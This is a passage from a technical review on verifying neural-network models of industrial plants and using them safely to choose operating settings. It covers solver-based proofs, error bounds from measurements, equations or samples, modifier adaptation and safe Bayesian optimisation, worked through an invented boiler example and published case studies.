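Most of the improvement came from better proposals. The method still finished on two networks in under 20 minutes when it used Bayesian search only for proposals, but finished on none when it used Bayesian search only for counterexamples. On the second network, the SMT solver alone made 3,254 proposals and rejected 3,253 of them, while the combined version made 76 and rejected 72. A rejected proposal may lie on an ordinary slope near the target value rather than at a false peak in the network, because both produce counterexamples.

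Bayesian search was not enough on its own either. On one network, it proposed some configurations whose close neighbours had considerably different values, and only the SMT check could establish which proposals were stable.

The problems were small. Brauße and colleagues released ten data sets, five for transmitters and five for receivers, with roughly 5 to 20 variables each, and they describe current use at Intel as similar in scale. The heat-exchanger networks that Roy and colleagues attacked had 102 inputs. Even at Intel's scale, three of the six searches did not finish in two days, although all three had proved a value of at least 0.95 by then.

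In the 2024 tool paper, Brauße and colleagues write that SMLP has helped suggest safe and optimised configurations for a number of real devices. One co-author works at Intel, which also funded the research. The 2022 and 2024 papers give bounds and running times for the models but no measurements of devices at the chosen settings. They are good evidence that the method can solve problems of this size, but much weaker evidence of how well the chosen settings work in hardware.

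### Checking a boiler twin against contracts

In *Contract-based Verification of Digital Twins*, Naeem and Seceleanu (2025) check a neural network without looking inside it. Their case study is a wood-fired burner that heats a boiler. The network takes temperatures, fuel and water levels, and alarm signals as input, and predicts later temperatures, the remaining wood and water, and whether the system will raise an alarm or request more wood.

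They wrote 14 contracts, each with an assumption and a guarantee. One contract assumes that the water is above its minimum level and guarantees that there is no low-water alarm and no signal to turn off the burner. Another requires the burner to shut down if a critical alarm lasts longer than five minutes. The contracts apply to moving averages of the values to reduce the effect of noise.

Naeem and Seceleanu express the contracts as timed automata, which are state diagrams with clocks that control when the system may change state. They run the twin in Simulink, a simulation program, and feed its inputs and predicted outputs into the automata. They then use UPPAAL, which explores all the reachable states of such automata, to look for broken contracts.

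They report three violations:

- The predicted boiler temperature stayed constant while the burner cooled, even after the burner had fallen below the boiling point.
- Noise in the predicted wood-request signal led to requests for more wood when there was already enough.
- Interference in the predicted low-water alarm shut down the burner although there was enough water.

The first suggests that the network learned heat transfer incorrectly. For the other two, Naeem and Seceleanu propose filtering the signals or adjusting the alarm thresholds, which would stop the false alarms without retraining the network.

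Engineers also have to check that a contract expresses what they mean. As printed, one query in the paper has UPPAAL search for a reachable state in which "enough water" implies "alarm or shutdown". An implication is true whenever its first part is false, so any reachable state with too little water satisfies the query, even if no false alarm ever occurs. The query should have joined the two parts with "and". The written contract on temperatures also allows the boiler temperature to stay constant as the burner cools, although the paper counts this as a violation.

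UPPAAL searches the automata exhaustively, but the automata contain only the network's inputs and outputs from the simulated runs, so the search misses any fault that appears only in other runs. This is testing by the definitions used here, although the paper calls it verification.

Bound propagation may be too loose to decide whether a property holds. Naeem and Seceleanu argue that their approach avoids this weakness, which is true, but it does so by not covering every input. It works with any type of network, and they report that it is fast enough to check a twin while the plant is running. When it finds a violation, engineers have a specific run to examine.

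For a ReLU network, a solver could check a contract about rising and falling temperatures by using two copies of the network, one with a higher input than the other. It would search for the increase in input that lowers the prediction the most. In the small network, it would find that raising the tilt from 0.7 to 1 lowers the prediction by 15 °C, which disproves the claim that the prediction always rises with tilt. If the largest fall were zero, the claim would be true for every input. The second copy doubles the number of neurons, and a contract about several time steps would need more copies.

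### Global solvers and exploitation

Every proof in this section is about f̂, so a global solver will always find a false dip, such as the earlier 0.02 by 0.02 one, if it contains the lowest predicted fuel use. Suppose the network predicts a fuel use of 96 in that dip, where the true value is 104, and is accurate elsewhere, where the lowest fuel use is 100. The solver would correctly prove that 96 is the lowest prediction, and the boiler would burn 4% more fuel than necessary.

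A weaker optimiser doesn't reliably avoid the dip. The dip covers 0.04% of the possible settings, so a search that runs every hour from a new random start has about a 97% chance of starting inside it at least once in a year. A stability requirement is a better solution because it can remove the reward for choosing the dip. With a tolerance of 0.02 in each direction, the region around any configuration is 0.04 wide and can't fit inside the dip. For a configuration in the dip, the worst predicted fuel use in that region is then close to the true 104, so the solver chooses the configuration at 100 instead.

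Proving a property over a tolerance region does not protect against a model error that covers the whole region. The boiler network trained on its operators' habits learned that less air cools the tubes, when it actually heats them. For air supplies within 0.05 of 0.35, a solver can prove that the predicted temperature is at most 564 °C, well below the 580 °C limit. On the day with unfavourable coal, the metal would be between 584 and 588 °C over the same range, so every setting covered by the proof would overheat the tubes.

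For a temperature limit, the stability requirement acts as an extra margin equal to the rise in predicted temperature within the tolerance. For the small network at a tilt of 0.5, a tolerance of 0.05 adds 1.5 °C. Where a network wrongly predicts a nearly constant temperature, the extra margin is close to zero, however steeply the real temperature changes. A larger tolerance excludes wider dips in the prediction but also reduces performance more. With the 572 °C limit, the highest acceptable tilt below 0.7 is 0.55 at a tolerance of 0.05 and 0.50 at a tolerance of 0.10.

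Engineers can also use a global solver to look for errors before they use the network to choose settings. For example, with the engine network that predicted negative emissions, minimising predicted emissions over all permitted inputs would have either exposed the fault or proved that no such prediction was possible. Adding the validity domain to the constraints focuses the search on settings the engineers might use. The search finds only errors that contradict something the engineers already know.

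The correctness of a proof about a model doesn't depend on the data used to train the model. The toy model in SMLP's manual learned from ten rows of data, and SMLP can prove its properties as rigorously as those of a model trained on millions of rows. Brauße and colleagues warn that a stable solution usually has few training points near it, so the model is likely to be inaccurate there. They propose adaptively sampling the real system within the solution's tolerance region and retraining the model, which then needs a new search and a new proof.

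## From a proof about the network to a claim about the plant

A solver can prove that the network's predicted temperature stays below some value throughout a region. To turn that into a claim about the metal, engineers also need a bound on the network's error in the same region. Suppose that at every configuration x in a set S, the network underestimates the plant's response by at most ε:

f(x) − f̂(x) ≤ ε.

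Suppose also that a solver has proved, for every x in S, that

f̂(x) ≤ limit − ε.

Adding the two inequalities gives f(x) ≤ limit, so the plant stays within the limit throughout S. If ε is 8 °C for the invented boiler, the solver must prove that the prediction never exceeds 572 °C.

Unlike a margin based on held-out error, ε holds at every configuration in S, so it doesn't matter how the search picks one.

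Engineers can prove the second inequality with the verification methods already described. The first concerns the plant, and they can try to establish it from measurements, known equations or random samples.

### Measurements and slopes

Engineers can bound the error at an unmeasured configuration x if they know the error at a nearby measured one, m, and how quickly the plant and the network can change in between:

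error at x ≤ error at m + (L_plant + L_network) · d.

Here d is the largest difference between x and m in any one setting. Each L is the most that the temperature can change per unit of distance when all the settings move together. If the metal temperature changes by at most 40 °C per unit of air and 20 °C per unit of burner tilt, L_plant is 60. Suppose L_network is 80, the error at every measured point is at most 1 °C, and every configuration lies within 0.05 of a measured point. The error is then at most

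1 + (60 + 80) × 0.05 = 8 °C,

which is where the 572 °C requirement comes from.

Without a bound on slopes, a perfect fit at the test points doesn't limit the error between them. *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the right answer is zero everywhere. The example function is zero at evenly spaced test points but climbs to 1 just beside each one. With 11 test points, it equals 1 over 98% of the range. Adding more points doesn't help, because the function can climb more steeply each time.

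A solver can calculate a slope bound for the network from its weights. Mukherjee and colleagues note that a crude bound is enough, as long as it is at least as high as the network's steepest slope. A crude bound does reduce performance somewhat, since every extra 20 °C per unit in the bound adds 1 °C to ε in the boiler example.

The plant's slope bound is much harder to obtain than the network's. If two measurements 0.1 apart differ by 4 °C, the slope must reach at least 40 °C per unit somewhere between them, but no number of measurements can prove that it never exceeds 60 °C per unit. Engineers have to justify the bound using physics, a simulator, or step tests with a safety factor. If the true bound is 120 rather than 60, the error margin ε should have been 11 °C, and a configuration with a predicted temperature of 572 °C could reach 583 °C. If a damper sticks and then jumps open, the plant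 may have no finite slope bound.

If engineers have a bound on the plant's slope, they can use it without the network. Suppose the metal measured 566 °C at m, where the network predicted 565 °C. At a configuration 0.05 away, the plant's slope bound means the metal can reach at most 566 + 60 × 0.05 = 569 °C. The network's prediction there is at least 565 − 80 × 0.05 = 561 °C, so adding ε gives 569 °C or more. The calculation through the network can never give a tighter bound than the direct one. Engineers can still use the network to find the configuration, but it doesn't strengthen the proof.

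Engineers can use a smaller ε if they know a range for each slope instead of only its maximum size. Suppose air changes the metal temperature by between −60 and −20 °C per unit on the plant, and by between −50 and −30 °C per unit in the network. The two slopes then differ by at most 30 °C per unit. If only the air changes, ε falls from 6.5 °C to 2.5 °C. Step tests could support the plant's range, and constraints during training can enforce the network's.

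The number of measurements needed also limits this method. Keeping every configuration within 0.05 of a measured point requires ten values of each setting, which means 100 points for two settings and 10 billion for ten. At four hours a point, the 100 points take 17 days and the 10 billion take over four million years. With many settings, engineers can cover only a small region around the configurations they intend to use.

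### Known equations

When engineers have an explicit formula for the plant, a solver can search for the largest difference between the formula and the network. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis (2022), in *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow*, do this for electricity grids. The AC power flow equations relate the voltages at the nodes of a grid, called buses, to the power entering or leaving at each bus and the current in each line. A network learns to reproduce these equations, and the solver then finds

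ε = maximum of f(x) − f̂(x)

for one output at a time. The search covers only voltages at which the network predicts that the grid's limits hold, because an optimiser that uses the network would stay there too.

In *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020), Venzke, Qu and colleagues had already calculated worst-case guarantees for networks that choose generator settings, using a linear approximation of the grid. The guaranteed worst-case errors were up to ten times larger than the largest errors found in conventional testing. The worst predictions lay at the edges of the training domain, and training on a wider domain than the one evaluated reduced the worst-case errors. Engineers can therefore improve a guarantee by collecting some data beyond the settings they plan to allow.

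The full AC equations contain products of voltages, which make the problem much harder. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis cite an earlier attempt on a 39-bus grid in which an exact solver did not finish within five hours. They solve an easier problem whose answer is never below the true maximum, and tighten it over ten rounds, each time adding the constraints that the previous answer violated most. The table compares their bounds on power errors with those that Gurobi, a commercial solver, found in the same running time.

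| Grid | Neurons | Inputs | Mean time per bound | Gurobi's bound divided by theirs, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 25 | 27 | 12 s | 8.5 to 10.1 |
| 57 buses | 50 | 113 | 274 to 325 s | 2.1 to 3.7 |
| 118 buses | 75 | 235 | 773 to 836 s | 0.9 to 2.2 |
| 200 buses | 100 | 399 | 2,297 to 2,560 s | 273 to 949 |

Gurobi did better in some cases, and in one it reached the exact answer almost a hundred times faster. At the times in the table, bounding both overestimates and underestimates for all 1,090 outputs of the largest network would take about two months on one machine, though the timed outputs were among the hardest. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis do not assess how large their bounds are, so their results show that engineers can calculate ε for such networks, but not that it is small enough to be useful.

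Another option is to solve the equations at the chosen settings. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) compares two designs. One predicts voltages. It was 6,780 to 60,397 times faster than a conventional solver, but left small mismatches between supply and demand. The other predicts power outputs and passes them to a power flow solver. It was only 40 to 140 times faster than the conventional solver, but it met all demand in every test.

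### When the equations describe a field

Many physical models are differential equations whose solution is a whole field of temperatures or pressures with no known formula. A solver can't compare the network's prediction with an unknown solution, but it can insert the prediction into the equation and calculate the residual, which is the difference between the two sides. *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Eiras, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) bounds the residual over the whole domain with a method called ∂-CROWN. The method applies bound propagation to the network's derivatives as well as its output, and repeatedly splits the domain where the bounds are loosest.

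∂-CROWN was tested on four networks from earlier work, each with two inputs, position and time. The table compares the largest squared residual found by random sampling with the upper bound proved with ∂-CROWN.

| Equation | Hidden layers | Largest in 10,000 samples | Largest in 1,000,000 samples | Proved bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 8 of 20 neurons | 0.0012 | 0.018 | 0.103 | 3 days |
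| Schrödinger | 5 of 100 neurons | 0.00073 | 0.00077 | 0.0056 | 14 days |
| Allen–Cahn | 6 of 40 neurons | 10.74 | 10.76 | 10.84 | 8 days |
| Diffusion–sorption | 7 of 40 neurons | 0.0011 | 21.09 | 21.34 | 28 days |

The times are for a laptop. Training each of the first three networks took less than 25 minutes, so proving the bound took hundreds of times longer.

A residual is not an error in temperature or pressure, and ∂-CROWN gives no guarantee about the error itself. Hsiang, George and Anandkumar (2026), in *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators*, convert one into the other with stability constants, which mathematicians derive separately for each equation. For the one-dimensional Poisson equation, which describes, for example, the steady temperature across a heated wall of thickness L, the conversion is

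error ≤ (L²/8) · residual + error at the boundary.

If the boundary values are exact and the residual is at most 0.8, the error is at most 0.1 for a wall of thickness 1 and at most 0.4 for a wall of thickness 2. Near a resonance, the constant relating the residual to the error bound can be very large, so the error can be large even when the residual is small.

Hsiang and colleagues also apply their method to a weather model with 572.5 million parameters, which takes at most a few hours on one graphics processor. They certify the highest temperature the model predicts in a region. This is a property of the network and does not bound its forecasting error. They calculate solution errors for simpler equations, and their networks for the Poisson equation had only one or two main layers.

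Several other papers cover particular types of equation. *Learn and Verify* (Tanaka and Yatabe, 2026) proves error bounds for ordinary differential equations. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (Liu, 2026) treats two equations from control engineering, one used to prove stability and the other to find the best control policy. *Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Anwer, Chenaud and colleagues, 2026) derives error intervals at individual points, with experiments that include three-dimensional elasticity. None of these problems is close to a furnace with turbulent flames, radiation and ash, so engineers shouldn't expect a ready-made ε for a whole boiler.

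### Checking one prediction at a time

Engineers may not need a bound over a whole region if they can check the configuration that the search returns. *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* (Dovelos, 2026) demonstrates such a check for the impedance of a medical electrode, its resistance to the current, in a model of heart tissue. The network predicts an electric potential with exactly the right values on the electrode and the ground, and a current that conserves charge exactly. The energy of the potential gives a lower bound on the impedance, and the energy of the current gives an upper bound. A separate program calculates both bounds and allows for rounding errors. Poor predictions widen the interval between them, but it still contains the model's true impedance.

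Dovelos tested two small networks inside and outside their training range. Its intervals were at most 0.0021% wide inside the range and 0.3% to 25% wide outside it, and all 32 contained the true value. Conformal intervals with 90% stated coverage contained the true value in 17 of 18 tests inside the range and in none of the 14 outside it. A prediction took about a millisecond, and the check took about a second.

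The interval is valid for any prediction, so it would also be valid for one an optimiser had picked, although Dovelos did not run an optimiser. Engineers could reject a configuration if the unfavourable end of its interval violated the limit.

The check also revealed a large error in a neural operator whose median error was only 0.36 millivolts on a field of one volt. The impedance calculated from its potential was 98% to 99% too low, and the check's interval for the impedance was over a thousand times wider than the impedance itself. The method requires the problem to be linear and steady, and Dovelos points out that it bounds only numerical error. It does not test whether the equations describe real tissue.

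### Equations that change over time

For control, engineers need a bound that covers a sequence of states. In *Neural Abstractions*, Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023) train a network N to approximate f, the equations for a system's rate of change. An SMT solver then searches a region for any state where the error exceeds a chosen bound. If it finds one, they add that state to the training data and retrain. If it proves there is none, the bound holds throughout the region. The solver checks the error directly, so this method needs no slope bound.

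The condition that the solver proves is

‖f(x) − N(x)‖ ≤ ε − δ,

where δ is the largest disturbance that the original equations allow. Abate and colleagues then add to the network's output an unknown disturbance of any size up to ε. They prove that every path the original system can follow is also a path of this enlarged model. If no path of the enlarged model reaches a dangerous state, the original system is safe too. The converse is false, because the enlarged model also has paths that the original system cannot follow.

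A small error in a predicted rate can add up over time. If a boiler network predicts the rate of temperature change to within 0.1 °C per minute, its temperature prediction could be off by 6 °C after an hour, or by more if the process amplifies deviations. According to *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (2023), the hard steps are building the enlarged model and calculating the states it can reach. Abate and colleagues mention that the largest model in an annual competition for such safety proofs had seven variables.

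Engineers can also use the disturbance δ to account for the difference between the equations and the plant. For a steady boiler, they can add the two errors in the same way. If a solver proves that the network is within 3 °C of the equations, and the metal runs at most 9 °C hotter than the equations predict, then ε is 12 °C and the network's prediction must be at most 568 °C. The 9 °C still has to come from measurements, because the solver can prove only how close the network is to the equations.

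### Random samples

Sometimes engineers have only a closed simulator, with no equations that a solver can read. In *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Driving Systems Based on Model Learning*, Li, Qin and colleagues (2022) bound a network's error in this situation by sampling. Their network predicts the smallest distance between a self-driving car and another road user in a simulated traffic scenario, from inputs that include speeds, starting distances and eight weather variables.

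They take K random scenarios and record the largest error, λ. A theorem then guarantees, with confidence 1 − η, that the error exceeds λ in at most a fraction p of all scenarios, provided that

p ≥ (2/K) · (ln(1/η) + 1).

They use p = 0.01 and η = 0.001, for which the formula requires 1,582 samples, regardless of the number of inputs. The samples must be independent, and the network must not have trained on them.

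A solver next checks that the predicted distance minus λ is at least 0.1 m for every combination of inputs. It confirmed this for three of ten scenarios. In one emergency-braking scenario that failed, the solver's counterexample had a seemingly safe predicted distance of 5.49 m, but λ was 6.87 m, so the network was too inaccurate to support a conclusion.

In a scenario where the car follows a pedestrian, λ was 13.44 m. Li and colleagues traced this to one abnormal run in 3,000, in which the car stopped in the road for no reason. After they discarded the run and retrained the network, λ fell to 0.71 m and the scenario passed. But the guarantee now covers only runs without such a stop, and the real driving system still sometimes stops this way. Li and colleagues could have kept the run by counting only errors in the dangerous direction, because a stopped car stays farther from the pedestrian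 than predicted.

The sampling bound allows the error to be any size on a fraction p of the inputs. For Eiras and colleagues' diffusion–sorption network, the largest squared residual in 10,000 samples was 0.0011. The formula then gives 99.9% confidence that the squared residual exceeds this value on at most 0.16% of the domain. A million samples included a point where it was 21.09, about 19,000 times larger. Both results can hold because the large residuals can all lie within that 0.16%.

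If scenarios are drawn at random, a 1% exceptional set leaves at most one in a hundred outside the guarantee, on average. But an optimiser doesn't choose settings at random. For the boiler's two settings, the exceptional 1% could be a corner with little air and high tilt that spans a tenth of each setting's range. If the network underestimates fuel use and temperature there, the optimiser may choose that corner every time. With ten settings, a block that spans 63% of each setting's range still contains only 1% of the configurations.

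More samples shrink the exceptional set but never remove it. Reducing p to one in a million takes 15.8 million samples, and the search could still end up in the part that remains. Li and colleagues add some training samples where the network's output is highest or lowest, which is where a search would go. This can improve the network, but these points aren't random draws, so the formula doesn't apply to them. A selection-aware audit avoids this problem by sampling the settings that the search chooses.

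### What remains unproved about the plant

| Source of ε | Assumption | Result | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements and slopes | The plant's response never changes faster than a stated rate | A bound at every configuration near the data | The number of measurements multiplies with each setting |
| Known equations | The equations describe the plant | A bound over a region, or for one prediction | Computing time, and the need for a suitable type of equation |
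| Random samples | Later configurations arise in the same way as the samples | A bound for all but a small fraction of configurations | The search may choose from that fraction |

A bound goes out of date as the plant wears. If fouling warms the boiler's tubes by up to 0.5 °C a week, the 8 °C bound has to grow to 10 °C after four weeks. The weekly figure comes from past records rather than a proof, and it may be wrong in an unusual month.

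Any comparison that uses a faulty sensor can miss an error. Suppose the tube thermometer reads 3 °C low and the network learned from its readings. The measured error is still 1 °C, but the real one may be 4 °C, so ε should be 11 °C. Proofs from equations have a similar weakness because their inputs come from the plant's instruments. If the steam is at 543 °C and its sensor shows 540 °C, the metal is also 3 °C hotter than a correct equation predicts.

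Unmodelled conditions are the most serious problem, because the temperature then depends on more than the inputs that the bound covers. Two measurements at the same air supply and tilt can differ by 10 °C if the coal has changed in between. Adding that 10 °C to the 8 °C bound, along with 2 °C for fouling and 3 °C for the sensor, gives an ε of 23 °C. The prediction would then have to be at most 557 °C, which could exclude every setting worth using. Calibrating the thermometer, recording the type of coal and measuring the tubes more often could reduce the extra 15 °C, but a stronger solver would not.

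## Applying the chosen settings to the plant and monitoring the model

The 23 °C allowance has to cover a change of coal, a month of fouling and a thermometer that reads low. Engineers can often use a smaller allowance if they move the boiler gradually towards the recommended settings, because each new reading already includes the effect of that day's coal and ash. They still need the part of the allowance that covers the thermometer's error.

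### A trial in small steps

A cautious trial goes roughly like this:

1. Engineers run the recommended configuration through a simulation that the network did not learn from. If they only have the simulator that supplied the training data, it can still reveal where the network copied it badly.
2. Operators review the recommendation next to the current settings. They may know about a sticking damper or a recent repair that none of the network's inputs record, and they can refuse.
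3. Before the first move, the engineers write down the size of each step, the predicted reading after it, the discrepancy that will end the trial, and the settings to return to.
4. The operators make one step and wait for the plant to settle. The engineers then compare the measured change with the predicted one.
5. If the discrepancy is too large, the operators go back to the earlier settings. Otherwise they take the next step, provided that even a pessimistic estimate of its effect stays within the limit.

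Suppose the invented boiler is running at an air supply of 0.50 with its tubes at 568 °C. The network predicts that each cut of 0.05 in air will warm the tubes by 2 °C. The search selects an air supply of 0.35, where the predicted temperature of 574 °C leaves the usual 6 °C margin. The engineers plan to reach it in three steps and agree to stop if any step warms the tubes by at least 3 °C more than predicted.

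After the first step the metal is 5 °C hotter, at 573 °C. That temperature is safe, but two more steps with the same effect would take the metal to 583 °C, and the discrepancy has reached the agreed 3 °C. The operators therefore return the air supply to 0.50.

The network may still be right. If noise and small changes in the coal give each measured step a standard deviation of 2 °C, a correct network has about a 7% chance of triggering the rule at any step, and a 19% chance over three steps. A false alarm wastes a few hours, but an overheated tube would be much worse. Returning to 0.50 also provides a second measurement. If the metal cools by 5 °C, the air supply probably caused the rise, but if it cools by only 2 °C, something else, such as the coal, has warmed it by 3 °C. Averaging several steps, as in the earlier step test, would give a more reliable answer.

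Reading the thermometer too early can hide the problem. If the metal approaches its new temperature with a time constant of 20 minutes, only 63% of the change has occurred after 20 minutes. The thermometer would show a rise of 3.2 °C instead of the full 5 °C, and the trial would continue.

### Modifier adaptation

If repeated steps confirm the 5 °C rise, the engineers can correct the network's predictions near the current settings and search again. Modifier adaptation does this systematically. It comes from real-time optimisation, in which a program recalculates a plant's best steady settings, typically every few hours or days. *On the equivalence between the modifier-adaptation and trust-region frameworks* (2013) traces the idea to work by Roberts in 1978.

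Let x_k be the current configuration. The corrected temperature prediction is

f̂_k(x) = f̂(x) + a_k + b_k·(x − x_k),

where

a_k = f(x_k) − f̂(x_k) and b_k = ∇f(x_k) − ∇f̂(x_k).

The symbol ∇ stands for the list of slopes, one for each setting. The number a_k corrects the predicted temperature at x_k, and b_k corrects how the prediction changes as the settings move away from x_k. The predicted cost needs only a slope correction of the same kind, because adding a constant to the cost does not move the minimum. The program solves the corrected problem, operators apply the resulting settings, and new measurements at those settings are used to calculate the next corrections.

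*Real-Time Optimization Meets Bayesian Optimization and Derivative-Free Optimization* (del Rio Chanona, Petsagkourakis and colleagues, 2020) explains why this works. Suppose the iterations converge, so that the corrected problem returns the configuration the plant is already at. That configuration meets the corrected model's first-order optimality conditions (the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker, or KKT, conditions), which mean roughly that no small move permitted by the limits would lower the cost. Because the corrected model has the same values and slopes as the plant there, the plant meets these conditions too. The result may still be only a local optimum, and the argument does not show that the iterations will converge.

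The more common approach, refitting the model to new measurements, lacks this property. If reducing the air and raising the burner tilt both save fuel and both heat the tubes, the best mix depends on the slopes. A refitted network could match today's temperature exactly but have the wrong slopes, and so lead to the wrong mix. *Simultaneous model identification and optimization in presence of model-plant mismatch* (2015) describes how repeated refitting and optimising can settle on settings that the plant's measured slopes show could still be improved.

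In the boiler example, the predicted metal temperature rises by 40 °C per unit of air removed, while the actual temperature rises by 100 °C. Both are 568 °C at the current setting, so a_k is zero and the slope correction is 60 °C per unit of air removed. The corrected prediction reaches 574 °C at an air supply of 0.44, which becomes the new recommendation. If the plant's response is linear between the current setting and 0.44, the metal will be at 574 °C at the new setting.

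#### Overshooting on the way

If the engineers had skipped the small steps and corrected only the temperature, because slopes are harder to measure, the setting would have swung further each time. At 0.50 the network's temperature is correct, so the program would make no correction and move the boiler straight to 0.35, where the metal would reach 583 °C. The correction would then be +9 °C, and the next recommendation would be 0.575, where the metal would be at 560.5 °C. The one after that would be about 0.24, where the metal would reach 594 °C.

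Engineers can damp the swings by moving only part of the way to each new correction:

a_k = (1 − η)·a_{k−1} + η·[f(x_k) − f̂(x_k)], with 0 < η ≤ 1.

They filter the slope corrections in the same way. With η = 0.4, the second recommendation in the example is 0.44, exactly the setting at which the metal is at 574 °C, and the program stays there. But the first move still went to 0.35 and overheated the tubes. Modifier adaptation can therefore pass through unsafe settings before it converges to a safe one, so engineers who use it still need a limit on the size of each move and a rule for turning back.

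#### Measuring the slopes

Del Rio Chanona and colleagues say that estimating the plant's slopes is the method's biggest burden. The simplest approach is to move each setting a little and measure the effect. With ten settings and four hours for each measurement, one round takes 40 hours. The measurements are also noisy. If the measured effect of a 0.05 step has an error with a standard deviation of 2 °C, the error in the slope has a standard deviation of 40 °C per unit, which is as large as the whole effect the network predicts. Larger steps reduce this error but bring the boiler closer to its limit.

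Some versions of the method therefore reuse earlier operating points or measure slopes only in the most important directions. Another option is to fit a Gaussian process to the difference between the plant and the model, using all the measurements so far. Del Rio Chanona and colleagues combine this with a trust region, which grows or shrinks according to how well the corrected model predicted the effect of the last move. Their correction levels off to a constant value far from any measurement. They tested the method on numerical examples, including a simulated bioreactor with a dozen decision variables, but not on a working plant.

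*Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (2021) points out that modifier adaptation corrects the optimisation problem without learning a better model of the plant. The network in the boiler example still has the wrong slope, and without the corrections the program would recommend 0.35 again.

### Safe Bayesian optimisation

Safe Bayesian optimisation requires every configuration it tries on the plant to meet the limits with high probability. Ordinary constrained Bayesian optimisation requires only the final configuration to meet them, as *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) explains. Engineers should therefore check which kind a software package offers before connecting it to a plant.

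The best-known method is SafeOpt, which Sui and co-workers introduced in 2015. It fits a Gaussian process, with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x), to measurements from the plant. For a temperature limit, SafeOpt may try x only if

μ(x) + β·σ(x) ≤ limit,

where β sets how cautious the method is. The configurations that pass form the safe set. Within it, the method looks for two kinds of candidate: those that might turn out to be the best, and those whose measurement might prove that further configurations are safe. It tries the most uncertain of all these candidates, updates the Gaussian process with the result and repeats. The safe set usually grows outwards from the starting point.

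On the boiler, suppose the Gaussian process has a prior mean of 568 °C everywhere, with s = 20 °C and ℓ = 0.2 in the earlier formula for the standard deviation. With β = 2 and one exact measurement of 568 °C at an air supply of 0.50, the method may lower the air supply to about 0.44. If it tries 0.45 and measures 573 °C, the safe set extends to about 0.41. If the response continues in a straight line, the metal is at 577 °C at that setting.

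#### The assumptions

SafeOpt needs at least one configuration that engineers already know to be safe. Its guarantee also assumes that measurement noise rarely takes extreme values, that the plant's response does not change during the search, and that the response is smooth in a precise mathematical sense. The correct β depends on the norm of the response, which measures how large and how wiggly the response is.

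In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) report that, to their knowledge, every earlier implementation replaced the theoretically valid β with a rule of thumb, usually 2. The guarantee doesn't hold under such rules, and their simulations showed that violations can result. They developed a version that calculates a valid β, but it needs an upper bound on the norm, and they know of no way to derive one from ordinary engineering knowledge.

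The distance ℓ over which the response changes is just as important. If the boiler's engineers had set ℓ to 0.5 instead of 0.2, the method could have gone directly from 0.50 to 0.35, where the metal is at 583 °C but the method would have calculated an upper bound of 579.7 °C. The 2026 review mentions a study by Wischnewski and co-workers in which badly chosen parameters of this kind caused safety violations.

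Fiedler and colleagues propose an alternative called LoSBO, which decides what is safe from a bound L on the plant's slope and a bound E on the measurement error. For the boiler, a configuration x would pass if a measured point m, with reading y, satisfies

y + E + L·|x − m| ≤ limit.

With L = 120 °C per unit and E = 2 °C, the first measurement permits a move of up to 0.083. Engineers can discuss whether 120 °C per unit is a reasonable bound, whereas the norm is harder to interpret. The bound is still an assumption about the plant, with the difficulties described in the previous section.

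#### Results on real machines

In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause used SafeOpt to tune two numbers in the position controller of a small four-rotor drone. The method chose from 10,000 combinations, some of which would certainly have crashed the drone. None of the combinations tried in 30 experiments fell below the safety threshold, and the final controller responded faster and more smoothly than the first. An ordinary Bayesian search would have begun with an unstable combination. Because Berkenkamp and colleagues used β = 2, the results are evidence that the rule of thumb worked on this drone, but they do not test the guarantee.

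*Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2022) describes a harder test, on a proton accelerator at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland. Protons lost from the beam can damage the machine, so protective circuits called interlocks monitor many signals and stop the beam if any signal exceeds its limit. The search had to reduce these losses while keeping 224 of the signals within bounds. The researchers used a signal's warning level as its bound if that was lower than the interlock limit. They also kept a 10% margin and, in the main version of the method, limited each step to 10% of the permitted range.

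They began at low beam intensity, where losses are smaller, and tuned five magnets. Two methods without safety constraints triggered interlocks, at steps 12 and 19, while the versions with constraints triggered none. A version without the step limit took about 1.5 times as long because the machine's feedback systems needed longer to settle after large moves.

Kirschner and colleagues tuned 16 magnets at full production intensity, using an earlier configuration with no margin and with all 224 signals combined into one. The main version completed two runs without interruption. Another version, also designed to be safe, triggered an interlock after about 110 steps. The researchers suggest that the combined signal may have changed too abruptly for the Gaussian process, or that noise may have pushed a signal over a limit it was already close to.

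Two clean runs are weak evidence of how often this method would trip the machine. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) cites a study of isotope separation in which safe Bayesian optimisation reduced constraint violations by about 80% but did not eliminate them.

#### Using the twin as a guide

Safe Bayesian optimisation can work without a learned twin, but it may then need many plant measurements. Mendez, Schena and colleagues combine the two in *Reinforcement Twinning via Twin-Calibrated Bayesian Policy Search and Replay-Driven Identification* (2026). They predict each control policy's real score by scaling the twin's prediction and adding a Gaussian process that learns the remaining difference from measurements. The search starts in a region around the policy that is best for the twin, and the region widens if measured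 results improve towards its edge.

In their simulated test, based on the flow through a wind farm, the twin's predicted scores were badly biased, but it still gave a useful starting point. Searches that ignored the twin eventually did better than searches that stayed too close to its optimum. The method deals with performance rather than safety limits, but engineers could model a temperature in a similar way, using the twin to predict the general trend and measurements to judge how far to trust it.

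### Systems in use

On 9 November 2026 Evonik Oxeno, part of the German chemical company Evonik, announced that it was using learned models at plants in Marl and Antwerp. According to Chemical Processing, a trade magazine, the models combine machine learning with physical equations and draw on more than a million simulations the company ran in advance. When the feedstock changes, they compute recommended operating conditions within seconds. In Evonik's published method, operators review each recommendation before changing anything, and the company is now developing a way to send recommendations to the control system automatically.

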